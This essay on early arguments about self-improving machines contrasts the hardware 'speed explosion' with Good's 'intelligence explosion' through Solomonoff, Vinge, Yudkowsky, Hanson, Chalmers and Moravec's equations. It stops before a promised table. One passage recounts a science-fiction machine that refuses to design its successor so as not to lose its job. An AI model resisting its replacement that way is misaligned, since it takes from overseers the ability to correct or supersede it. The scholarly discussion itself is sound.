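# Speed explosion and intelligence explosion in early arguments about self-improving machines

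## Two ways a machine could speed up its own improvement

Since the late 1950s, writers on artificial intelligence have argued that once machines can do the research that improves machines, progress will accelerate out of control. They have given two main reasons, which depend on different mechanisms.

One way is for the machine to design faster hardware for itself. Suppose the researchers who design computers are themselves programs running on computers. When they build a computer that is twice as fast, they move onto it, think twice as fast, and finish the next one in half the time. In this speed explosion, the time between generations shrinks towards zero, although the researchers never become cleverer.

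The other way is to increase ability. Suppose humans build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than any that humans could design, and so better than itself, and its successor can do the same. This is the intelligence explosion, and ability would keep rising even if every generation thought at the same speed.

Writers often pair the argument from speed with one about the number of machine researchers. Cheaper computing lets the same budget run more of them, and the additional researchers make computing cheaper still. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called this the population explosion.

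### The basic concepts

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Writers on runaway progress have stretched it to cover other quantities. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a mailing list that "computer power" doubles every two years. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing halves every four years. The number of transistors can double, or the cost of computing can halve, without any single chain of calculations finishing sooner. A researcher who has to think one step after another gains speed only if that chain runs faster.

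Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a mind has done. A mind running at twice human speed experiences two subjective years in each calendar year. The argument for a speed explosion needs this idea because its central assumption is that each doubling of hardware speed takes a fixed amount of subjective time, no matter who does the thinking or how fast they think.

For these arguments, human-level AI is a machine that can do research about as well as a human researcher, though definitions vary. Chalmers defines it by the intelligence of an average human and uses a separate term, AI+, for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Solomonoff required problem-solving near the human level in the fields the machine was designed for, presumably mathematics, science and industry. The definition matters because a speed explosion can begin with a machine that only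 equals the engineers it replaces, while the intelligence explosion, as usually stated, begins with one that surpasses them.

The remaining concept is the difference between exponential growth and finite-time divergence. A quantity that doubles every two years grows exponentially. After twenty years it is about a thousand times larger, after forty about a million times, and at every date, however distant, it is still a finite number. Now let each doubling take two subjective years of work by researchers who run on the hardware they are improving. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months, and the waits add up to a fixed total:

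2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The researchers complete ten doublings, a thousandfold gain that would otherwise have taken twenty years, about a day and a half before the fourth anniversary. Infinitely many doublings fit in before the anniversary, so in the equations speed becomes infinite on that date, which will not happen with any real computer. Solomonoff, whose own model also had an "infinity point", remarked that such infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are no longer valid. The date still gives a rough idea of how soon, on the stated assumptions, progress would reach whatever real limit there is.

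### Who proposed which explosion

The argument from ability came first. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas, Luke Muehlhauser quotes Alan Turing's 1951 expectation that machines would outstrip human powers soon after machine thinking began. He credits the statistician I. J. Good with describing a specific possible mechanism for this in 1959.

Good had described the idea in a lecture at IBM on 17 December 1958, which IBM issued the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Most of the lecture is about perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. Near the end, Good observes that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The full phrase "intelligence explosion" appears in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*,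 drafted in 1963 and published in 1965. The IBM lecture also anticipated electronic components that might, within ten years, run a million times as fast as those of the brain. Good offered this speed as a reason to think that an artificial brain was feasible, but the explosion in Good's argument comes from better designs.

Solomonoff's 1985 article describes a different kind of runaway improvement. As computing gets cheaper, the number of machine researchers grows, and their growing number makes computing cheaper at an increasing rate. Chalmers later credited the article with the argument for a speed explosion and mentioned its discussion of population in a footnote. The equations fit a population explosion better than a speed explosion, because the quantity that goes to infinity is the effective size of the computer science community, and no term represents how fast an individual member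 thinks.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) combined gains in intelligence with gains in speed. He expected machines of greater than human intelligence to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He also recognized that a machine could gain speed without becoming more intelligent in other ways. A human-equivalent mind running very fast would have only "weak superhumanity", and "strong superhumanity" would require more than a higher clock speed.

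By November 1996, the speed explosion had become a separate argument, made during a dispute about the intelligence explosion. On the extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, Yudkowsky had claimed that smarter beings are better at inventing still smarter beings and that everything therefore goes to infinity. Robin Hanson, then at Caltech, objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied with an argument about hardware instead. He said that if computing power doubles every two subjective years, it goes to infinity four years after machine researchers reach human equivalence, without any gain in smartness. He called this "recursive Moore's Law". Hanson (1996) answered the next day, objecting first that computer power does not equal smartness. Chalmers would draw the same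 distinction fourteen years later, but neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave it a name.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), expressed the hardware loop as differential equations. They yield an ordinary Moore's law if a constant number of unassisted humans do the research, and a singularity at a definite time if computers do it at a rate proportional to their own speed. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) replaced the note with a tidier version. Both titles use Vinge's name, which is a little odd because Vinge had written that superhumanity was the essence of the matter, and the 1999 equations, which track the world's stock of knowledge and the memory and speed of its computers, have no variable for it.

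Chalmers gave the argument from speed its name and called the two explosions logically independent, meaning that either could in principle happen without the other. In a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion, machine engineers no more talented than human ones would do centuries of thinking in a calendar month. In an intelligence explosion without a speed explosion, each generation of machines would be more capable than the one before but would take just as long to design the next. To keep the two apart, Chalmers stipulated that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence.

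The two processes are logically independent, but each can help the other, and Chalmers thought they worked particularly well together. In his example, a machine needs two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If every generation can repeat this, infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level. The four-year limit comes entirely from the faster hardware. Without the doubling of speed, intelligence would rise by 10% every two calendar years, which is exponential growth with no final date. Larger improvements at each step would not create a final date, because only finitely many two-year steps fit before any given date. Without faster hardware, an intelligence explosion could have a finite date only if greater intelligence itself shortened the steps quickly enough for their lengths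 to add up to a finite total, which Chalmers's example does not assume.

### One word for several claims

Readers understandably conflated these arguments, because writers used the word "singularity" for all of them. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought the word into the discussion in 1958, when he recalled John von Neumann speaking of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge, who took up the word in a 1983 opinion piece, judged that von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress rather than superhuman minds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* introduced the word to a much larger public.

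In 2010, Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* listed nine meanings of the term. One is accelerating change, and another is the point where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. A third is infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg said few people, if any, find plausible. Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" had led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the subject as unphysical. Chalmers distinguished three senses. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers adopted the core sense, which is Good's loop of machines designing better machines. It requires neither a speed explosion nor any infinity.

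Yudkowsky's *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) is the best-known attempt to sort out the confusion. It gives each school a modest core claim and a bolder strong one. The Accelerating Change school, whose leading advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change produces further change and so speeds up. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive. The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky identifies with Vinge, holds that minds smarter than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that they will make it wholly unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school, represented by Good and Yudkowsky, holds that minds able to improve intelligence will use the gain to improve it further. Its strong claim is that each improvement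 sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky complained that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the school that says nobody can predict what such minds will do and the school that expects them to outpace the old trend.

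Kurzweil's claim differs more fundamentally from both explosions because it does not require machine researchers. In Sandberg's summary of Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", each stage of an evolutionary process, such as biological evolution, supplies more capable methods for the next. Human engineers with steadily better tools would fit this description. Kurzweil adds that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, but even this faster curve stays finite at every date. Critics have sometimes treated Kurzweil's school as the whole subject. In *Singular Simplicity*, for example, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) introduced the singularity as exponential technological growth taken to its logical conclusion. Exponential growth has no such end point, and doubts about extrapolating past trends do not settle what would happen if machines took over the research.

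The 2007 essay does not treat the speed explosion separately, although Yudkowsky had argued for one eleven years earlier. It includes speed in the strong claim of the Intelligence Explosion school, where progress shifts from the pace of neurons to the pace of transistors. A reader who keeps the three schools apart can therefore still mistake an argument about fast hardware for one about better minds. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) separates these ideas more carefully. It lists larger, faster and better-designed minds separately, and distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general acceleration of technology.

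A research community can grow separately in how fast its members think, how many of them there are, and how good they are. A researcher who thinks ten times faster can take ten steps of a long derivation in the time one step used to take. Ten researchers can work on ten derivations at once, but they cannot take the tenth step of any of them before the ninth. A better researcher may see that the derivation is unnecessary. Better hardware directly increases speed and number, since faster chips give faster researchers and cheaper chips give more of them. It raises quality only if extra computing can be turned into better thinking, a further assumption that Hanson did not accept in 1996.

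## How smarter machines would design still smarter ones

The argument from ability starts with Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than any human does. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

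I. J. Good's argument left out a step that Chalmers later supplied. Humans designed M1, the first machine smarter than they are, so if M1 can design a machine, M2, that is better than any humans could design, M2 is also better than M1. If M2 is in turn a better designer than M1, the same reasoning leads to M3, and the sequence continues as long as each machine builds the better machine it is able to design.

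Good had made the point before, and the 1965 article refers readers to three earlier pieces: a 1951 book review, the IBM lecture, and a 1962 chapter on the social implications of artificial intelligence. The lecture's requirement was weaker than the article's, since the machine did not have to beat people at everything. That weaker requirement may be enough. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thought that ultraintelligence was far more than the process needed to get started. Chalmers agreed that a system well below human level could start it in principle, provided it could improve itself or design better successors, though he considered humans the clearest example of a system that could do so.

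Good also answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual way of making human brains is easier. Good accepted that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. That claim is much stronger than his argument requires, and he gave no evidence for it. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers took unwillingness more seriously. He thought that if anything stopped an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be a choice by humans or machines not to continue.

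### What the argument assumes

The word "smarter" has to mean something when applied to very different systems. Many psychologists believe that a general intelligence underlies human performance on many tasks, but others do not, and even a measure that works for people might not work for machines. Chalmers showed that the argument does not need the word. It needs some ability such that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming might be such an ability. If it is, and humans can build a better programmer than themselves, programming ability will explode. Other abilities will rise with it to the extent that they depend on it or that better programmers can build them into machines. Chalmers found such a rise more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

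The argument works only if a more intelligent machine is also a better designer of machines. The first ultraintelligent machine meets this condition by Good's definition, because a machine that surpassed people at everything except design would not count as ultraintelligent. The definition does not guarantee the same for M2 and M3, which might be better than their predecessors at proving theorems or translating poetry but no better at designing machines.

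Even if every machine is a better designer than the last, the improvements could be tiny, so the argument works only if a gain in the designer produces a large enough gain in the design. Chalmers regarded this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. His version, the proportionality thesis, holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. In a 2012 reply to critics, he recounted a parody that a teacher in a Berkeley audience had suggested. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, yet few people would expect the explosion. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably turn out pupils who are 10% better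 at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. Defenders of Good therefore have to explain why designing machines is different. They can point out that a designer may replace the brain, while a teacher has to work with the one the pupil already has. That removes the limit set by the brain, but it does not show that better designers produce proportionately better designs.

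Finally, the argument requires that enough better designs exist for machines to far surpass human ability. Intelligence could still have an upper bound beyond that point.

### Ten percent every two years

Without the gain in speed, each generation in Chalmers's example is 10% more intelligent than the one before and takes two calendar years to design the next. Twenty generations take 40 years and raise intelligence by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7.

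The figure is meaningful only on a scale where it makes sense to multiply scores. If the first machine scores 100, the last scores about 673. Someone could equally well score the same machines by the base-10 logarithm of that number, which rises from 2 to 2.83, or 41%, and grows by a smaller percentage with each generation. Chalmers conceded that for almost any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore asked for a measure close enough to ordinary judgments of intelligence that a very high score would mean what people take it to mean.

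Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, each half the previous one. After four generations, intelligence is about 20% above the starting point. All later generations together add less than two percentage points, so the total gain levels off at about 21.4%. Every machine in this series is smarter than its designer, as Good's reasoning requires, but there is no explosion.

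The table compares halving with three other ways returns could change. It shows intelligence as a multiple of its starting value. Each generation still takes two years.

| Gain in successive generations | After 20 years | After 40 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 11%, 12.1%, ... (each gain a tenth larger than the last) | 4.4 | 134 | Faster than exponential growth |
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 6.7 | Exponential growth |
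| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... (10% divided by the number of the generation) | 1.33 | 1.42 | No ceiling, but doubling takes over 1,200 years |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... (each gain half the last) | 1.21 | 1.21 | Levels off at about 1.21 |

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his premises already excluded such a series, because he counted a machine as the next generation only if it exceeded its designer by at least a fixed amount. This keeps the argument valid but leaves open whether each machine can design a successor that exceeds it by that amount. Chalmers called this the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it.

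His own argument for proportionality is brief. He expected a 10% gain in the relevant abilities to lead to intellectual breakthroughs, which would make the next gain much larger than 10%. He observed that the fairly small difference between Turing and an average person meant that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. This example shows that a modest advantage can determine whether someone invents a thing at all, but not how a machine's intelligence depends on its designer's, since Turing's computers had very little of the kind of intelligence in question.

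Chalmers makes a stronger argument when he says that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a figure he offered as an example, then 49 generations, each 10% more intelligent than the last, are enough. Diminishing returns that began after the fiftieth generation would not prevent superintelligence.

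At two years each, those 49 generations would take 98 years. Good's argument includes no figure for how long a generation takes, so it gives an order of events but no dates. He estimated dates separately. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and listed this among conclusions that he described as mainly his own opinions. In the IBM lecture he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. He also expected a very short transition from having no very good machine to having a great many, because he supposed that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to a "critical size". Chalmers also needed an extra premise to claim that superintelligence would come soon after machines surpassed humans, namely that the machines would run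 on much faster hardware than the brain.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction illustrates why the gain per generation does not by itself determine the speed of an intelligence explosion. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each fission led on average to 1.0006 further fissions, and the reaction doubled in intensity every two minutes. It was that slow because it depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerge after a delay. With the same multiplication factor but no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, two intelligence explosions with a 10% gain per generation could differ greatly in speed if one needed a new chip factory at every step and the other needed only a change to its own code.

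### When each improvement is harder than the last

In November 1996, Hanson objected that smarter beings might take longer over each step. Whether they would depends on how much work the next improvement requires and how much work the current designers can do in a year.

Suppose each generation can do 10% more design work per year than the last. If each 10% gain in intelligence also requires 10% more work than the last, the two effects cancel and every step takes two years, as in the example above. If it requires 20% more work, each step takes about 9% longer than the one before. Twenty generations then take 103 years instead of 40, and the twentieth alone takes more than ten years. Intelligence still rises without limit, but ever more slowly. If each gain requires only 5% more work, the steps get shorter. Twenty generations then take about 27 years, and the infinite series takes 44. In that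 case, intelligence would diverge in finite time even without faster hardware.

So progress could run away if difficulty rises by 5% per generation and slow down if it rises by 20%, and in 1996 nobody had a way to measure the rate. Hanson said only that we know "far too little" to exclude the bad case. We also know too little to assume it. Yudkowsky's answer, about faster hardware, did not settle how fast the difficulty rises.

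Two years later Hanson gave reasons for expecting it to rise quickly. Yudkowsky had by then proposed a "seed AI", a program that rewrites its own code to become more intelligent. Its intelligence would take off once each gain let it improve the code enough to produce another gain at least as large. Hanson replied that humans had been improving themselves for a hundred thousand years, with discouraging results. He argued that people try the easy, valuable improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being smarter later on. Such improvements are also rare, and most growth comes from accumulating many small ones, and from the whole economy improving together rather than any one creature improving itself. This last point is a problem for Good's definition, which compares the machine with any single person. Large organizations design computers, drawing on suppliers and on decades of other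 people's research, so a machine could outdo every individual engineer without outdoing all of them together.

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, supports the point about easy improvements with data from other fields. He compares research to fishing in a pond that no one restocks. The first fish caught are near the surface and easily fooled, while the later ones are deeper and warier. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 US-approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so handing the work to machines will not remove it. Even a small decline in productivity, compounded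 over many cycles of self-improvement, would greatly slow progress.

These figures are good evidence that ideas get harder to find. They are weaker evidence against Good, because his argument depends on how much more a smarter researcher would discover, and researchers in the 2000s were not much more intelligent than those of the 1950s. Thorstad has shown that the work needed for each improvement rises, but not that it rises faster than the ability of designers who are themselves improving.

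Yudkowsky also objected to using human history as a guide. Agriculture, science and computers made later discoveries easier, but none of them let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic procedures their brains follow. A machine might make all the equivalent changes to itself. On this view, economic history shows how fast progress goes when people can't redesign their own brains.

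### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky instead used a process that did change brains to argue against the view that intelligence has sharply diminishing returns, with each further step in performance taking exponentially more effort. Suppose the return on thinking is the base-10 logarithm of the amount of thinking put in. A machine that spends 1,000 units on improving itself gets back 3. Adding those 3 units to the first 1,000 raises the return to only 3.0013, and further rounds barely change it. Yudkowsky called this outcome an "intelligence fizzle".

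If brains were like that, Yudkowsky argued, human evolution should have slowed dramatically. Natural selection would have needed perhaps ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In his illustration, the later interval was actually shorter, lasting 1.8 million years compared with 3.2 million for the earlier one. He acknowledged that anyone can choose convenient fossils as markers, so he also relied on brain size, which rose over the period at a steady or somewhat accelerating rate.

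The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so its growth is evidence of how much additional thinking was worth. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If additional thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor using less energy, and the brain would shrink. Instead, human brains became about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, even as their internal organization presumably improved. Economists call a similar pattern the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light. Yudkowsky inferred that better organization had made additional brain tissue more valuable, though he admitted that this is little guide to how much more. It does count against any theory in which a modest gain in intelligence always requires a hundred times the hardware.

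One objection is that selection for intelligence may have grown much stronger as our ancestors competed more and more by outwitting one another, in which case steady progress could hide falling returns on that selection. Yudkowsky thought that selection probably had intensified, but that the mathematics of evolution limits how far returns could have fallen. A mutation that increases an animal's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of size *N*. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations to do so, while one with a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and takes about 18,000 generations. If each improvement to the brain had come to bring almost no reproductive advantage, brain evolution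 would have nearly stopped.

However, the formula measures reproductive success, and a small mental advantage can bring a large reproductive one, for example when everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest. A machine trying to improve its own design gets no such bonus, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that this weakens the evidence. The fact that intelligence evolved here may also make it look easier to evolve than it is, because nobody exists to notice the planets where it proved too hard.

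Natural selection did not become a better designer as brains improved. Yudkowsky reasoned that if roughly constant selection pressure produced steady gains, a machine that became a better designer with every gain should produce accelerating ones. He recognized that a problem may be easy for evolution and hard for engineers, but he expected the reverse to be more common because engineers can plan ahead. For instance, evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because half-finished versions are of no use to an animal.

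The evidence makes a severe fizzle hard to believe, at least up to the human level. But it cannot settle the dispute with Hanson, because his objection could hold without anything as severe as a fizzle. In the example above, a 20% rise in difficulty per generation was enough to lengthen the steps, and a few skulls spread over five million years are too little evidence to distinguish a 20% rise from a 5% one.

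### Were the gains a one-time event?

Yudkowsky also considered the objection that better brains could not repeat the success of humans. Humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but there are many more humans, and they can tell one another what they have learned. Perhaps a small improvement in the brain took our ancestors past the threshold for language, after which knowledge could build up from one generation to the next. A species can cross that threshold only once, so if most of the human advantage came from crossing it, we can infer little from that advantage about what a still better brain would achieve.

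Some of the advantage must come from individual brains. Yudkowsky doubted that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another and had a million years to do it. Language and individual intelligence depend on each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The threshold theory explains the gap in achievements better than it explains the fossils. Brains were growing for millions of years before anyone wrote anything down, and the benefits of larger brains must have outweighed the drawbacks during that time, though early forms of communication may have been among those benefits.

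Another version of the reply is that the threshold is generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so it gains nothing by becoming more general. This resembles the result in computer science that a simple universal computer can simulate any other computer, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky found this version much weaker, because a mind can simulate another's thinking without understanding it. A patient immortal with enough paper could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and still not understand the linear algebra that the simulated von Neumann was doing.

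He took the argument from language more seriously and worked through several points for and against it. Humans may have only just become able to share knowledge, since they pass it on slowly through speech and writing, while machines might copy whole skills from one to another. But the first small amount of sharing might have brought most of the benefit, in which case perfect sharing would add much less. Yudkowsky countered that the printing press came long after speech and writing and still seems to have brought larger gains than either. This is a reason to expect a great deal from machines that share what they know, but it isn't evidence for Good's loop, because printing spread knowledge among people whose brains had stayed the same.

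## How faster researchers would shorten each hardware generation

In November 1996, Hanson suggested that smarter beings might take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that a "recursive Moore's Law" made this worry irrelevant, because researchers who doubled their speed every two subjective years could finish any task, however steeply its difficulty rose.

That is true mathematically. Every doubling gives each researcher two more subjective years, so infinitely many doublings would give unlimited time to think within four calendar years. If one gain in intelligence took a thousand subjective years of work and the next took a million, the researchers would still finish both within the four years. But a thousand subjective years correspond to 500 doublings, which would multiply the original speed by a number with 151 digits. If progress instead stopped after twenty doublings,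 the researchers would be running about a million times as fast as at the start, but each would have had only 40 subjective years to think. At that speed they could solve a thousand-year problem in under nine hours, but a problem a million times harder would take them more than nine centuries. Steeply rising difficulty can therefore hold up even extremely fast researchers, as long as their speed is finite.

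Hanson answered on 17 November. He objected that computer power is not smartness, and he asked for a more detailed argument that the doubling time would stay fixed when measured in subjective years. The second point is more basic, because what researchers could do with extra speed matters only if they get it, and Yudkowsky had simply asserted that they would.

Another subscriber, William Kitchen (1996), worked out the probable reasoning. Human designers do not think faster when computers improve, so the two calendar years that a doubling takes have also been two subjective years. If the designers sped up along with their machines, a doubling should still take two subjective years but less calendar time. Kitchen himself did not accept this argument, because better design tools and a growing workforce had already been helping to keep Moore's law going.

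### "Staring into the Singularity"

The argument reached later readers mainly through Yudkowsky's web essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He announced the essay to the list in *Sites* (1996), the day after Hanson's reply, and described it as an attempt to emphasize how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. In *Whose fault are the infinities?* (1999), Yudkowsky dated the essay's first version to early 1996, so he may have been summarizing something already written when he gave Hanson the argument. He also asked whether anyone before him had suggested that the process might actually go to infinity. Solomonoff had suggested this eleven years before the essay, though in a model where the research community grew in size.

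Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes the essay's central passage more fully than Chalmers does. The passage includes the question "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?" and then states Moore's law in three ways: computing speed doubles every two years, every two years of work, or every two subjective years of work. As long as humans do the research at a steady pace, these statements agree, so past progress can't show which of them is the real regularity. They give different predictions only when the researchers speed up. The essay adopts the version in subjective years, which leads to the same four-year series.

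Hutter called this the most compelling argument for a singularity. He observed that, if the argument is valid, Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown. The law would fail because progress, measured in calendar time, becomes enormously faster, not because it slows, as people usually expect.

Yudkowsky's figures varied. On 18 November, Michael Lorrey (1996) told the list that the usual doubling time for computers of equivalent cost was eighteen months. Ten days later, Yudkowsky also used eighteen months in *Nanotechnology* (1996), a letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. That shortens the wait for infinity from four years to three. He put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and computers of the time at 10¹², a gap of 100,000 times. Closing it takes between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 25 years, and adding the three-year wait gives his date of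 approximately 2025.

This calculation assumes that a computer with as much processing power as a brain can do research, whereas Chalmers thought software was the bigger obstacle. Yudkowsky told his correspondent that the arguments were "totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria also doubles at regular intervals but does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria cannot think. He later stopped endorsing the date and the argument from hardware trends.

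### From a series to a continuous curve

With a two-year doubling time, the researchers run at 2ⁿ times their starting speed after *n* doublings, when 4/2ⁿ years remain before the fourth anniversary. At each upgrade, therefore, their speed relative to the start equals 4 divided by the number of years remaining. They run four times as fast as at the start when one year remains, and sixteen times as fast when three months remain.

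This kind of curve is a hyperbola. The name confused a subscriber who looked up the "hyperbolic functions" in a calculus reference and found that they never reach infinity at a finite date. Hal Finney (1999) explained on the list that those functions are related to the exponential. He gave world population as an example of a true hyperbola, because it had roughly followed a constant divided by the number of years remaining until 2040. Population growth fell below this path in the 1970s, as Sandberg also mentions, so a long record of hyperbolic growth does not show that it will continue to infinity.

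The total of four years depends on how often the researchers change computers. If they wait four subjective years for each new machine, which is then four times as fast as the last, the generations last 4, 1, 1/4, ... calendar years and add up to five years and four months. If they instead switch to a 41% faster machine every subjective year, which is the same rate of progress, the total is 3.4 years. Upgrading every two subjective months reduces the total to just under three years.

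In the limit, they benefit from every improvement as soon as they make it. Let *s* be their speed, starting at 1. If researchers of constant human speed did the work, computing speed would grow in proportion to its current level:

ds/dt = s/τ, where τ = 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.9 years

The value of τ is the one that makes speed double every two years. Researchers running at speed *s* do *s* subjective years of work per calendar year, so everything happens *s* times as fast:

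ds/dt = s × s/τ = s²/τ

The solution that starts at 1 is

s = 1/(1 − t/τ)

and it reaches infinity when *t* equals τ, about two years and eleven months after the start. The first doubling takes 1.44 years instead of 2, because the researchers no longer spend the whole of it working at their original speed. The second takes 0.72 years instead of 1, and each later one is shorter than its counterpart in the series by the same 28%.

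The researchers would see the outside world slow down rather than their own work speed up, since each doubling would still take them two subjective years. Hutter pointed out that if speed grows hyperbolically, they would experience an infinite future in a finite amount of calendar time, and the outside world would eventually appear to stop.

### Moravec's equations

Hanson was still asking for the missing argument in September 1998, during an online discussion of Vinge's claims. He wrote that to judge Vinge's dates, people would have to say how rapidly progress increases with processor speed. Yudkowsky declined to provide the kind of equations economic forecasters use. He said such equations had never successfully predicted the course of the human race, and that he had enough confidence in his rough models not to disguise them with "impressive mathematical uniforms".

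Moravec provided some equations the following February. He let *W* stand for the world's knowledge and *V* for the memory and speed of its computers, and assumed that each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor:

V = exp(W)

where exp(W) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *W*. Moravec was thinking of innovations that work independently. A better sorting method might halve the computation a task needs, a simpler processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a new kind of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they improve performance eightfold.

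If a constant number of unassisted humans add to knowledge at a steady rate, then d*W*/d*t* = 1 and *V* = exp(*t*), which is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the research at a rate proportional to their speed, then d*W*/d*t* = *V*. The solution is *V* = −1/*t* for negative *t*, and *V* goes to infinity as *t* approaches 0. This is the continuous speed explosion in different units. *V* grows at a rate of *V* × d*W*/d*t*, so its growth rate is proportional to *V* when humans do the research and to *V*² when computers do.

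Moravec considered a mixture most realistic, with humans working at their old pace while computers gradually overtake them. In that case dW/dt = 1 + V, and

V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1)

Suppose humans alone would double computing power every two years. Six years before the singularity, computers contribute a seventh as much research as humans, and two years later a third as much. They contribute as much as humans exactly two years before the singularity. This last period is shorter than τ because humans keep working alongside the machines.

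Moravec thought that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing stock of it may take more and more computation. He therefore tried weaker formulas. The singularity remained when computing power grew as the exponential of the square root of knowledge, or even of its fourth root. It also remained when V = W², which follows if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. It disappeared when he set V = W.

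Moravec was surprised that the boundary lay between V = W and V = W², but a simplified version with separate steps makes it easier to see. Suppose that gaining the next unit of knowledge takes 1/V years. If V doubles with every unit, the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... and add up to 2 years. If V = W², they are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... and add up to about 1.64 years. If V = W, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., and their sum grows without limit. Each step is quicker than the last in all three cases, but the steps shorten fast enough to all fit before a fixed date only in the first two.

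In October 2003 Moravec examined the boundary more closely with a single equation, in which *x* is the growing quantity and starts at 1:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with the solution x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ

It reaches infinity at *t* = *n*. When *n* is 1, the exponent is 2, as in the speed explosion. As *n* increases, the exponent approaches 1 and the singularity comes later, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

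The table converts Moravec's result into years. In every row, *x* initially grows at a rate that would double it every two years if the rate stayed constant.

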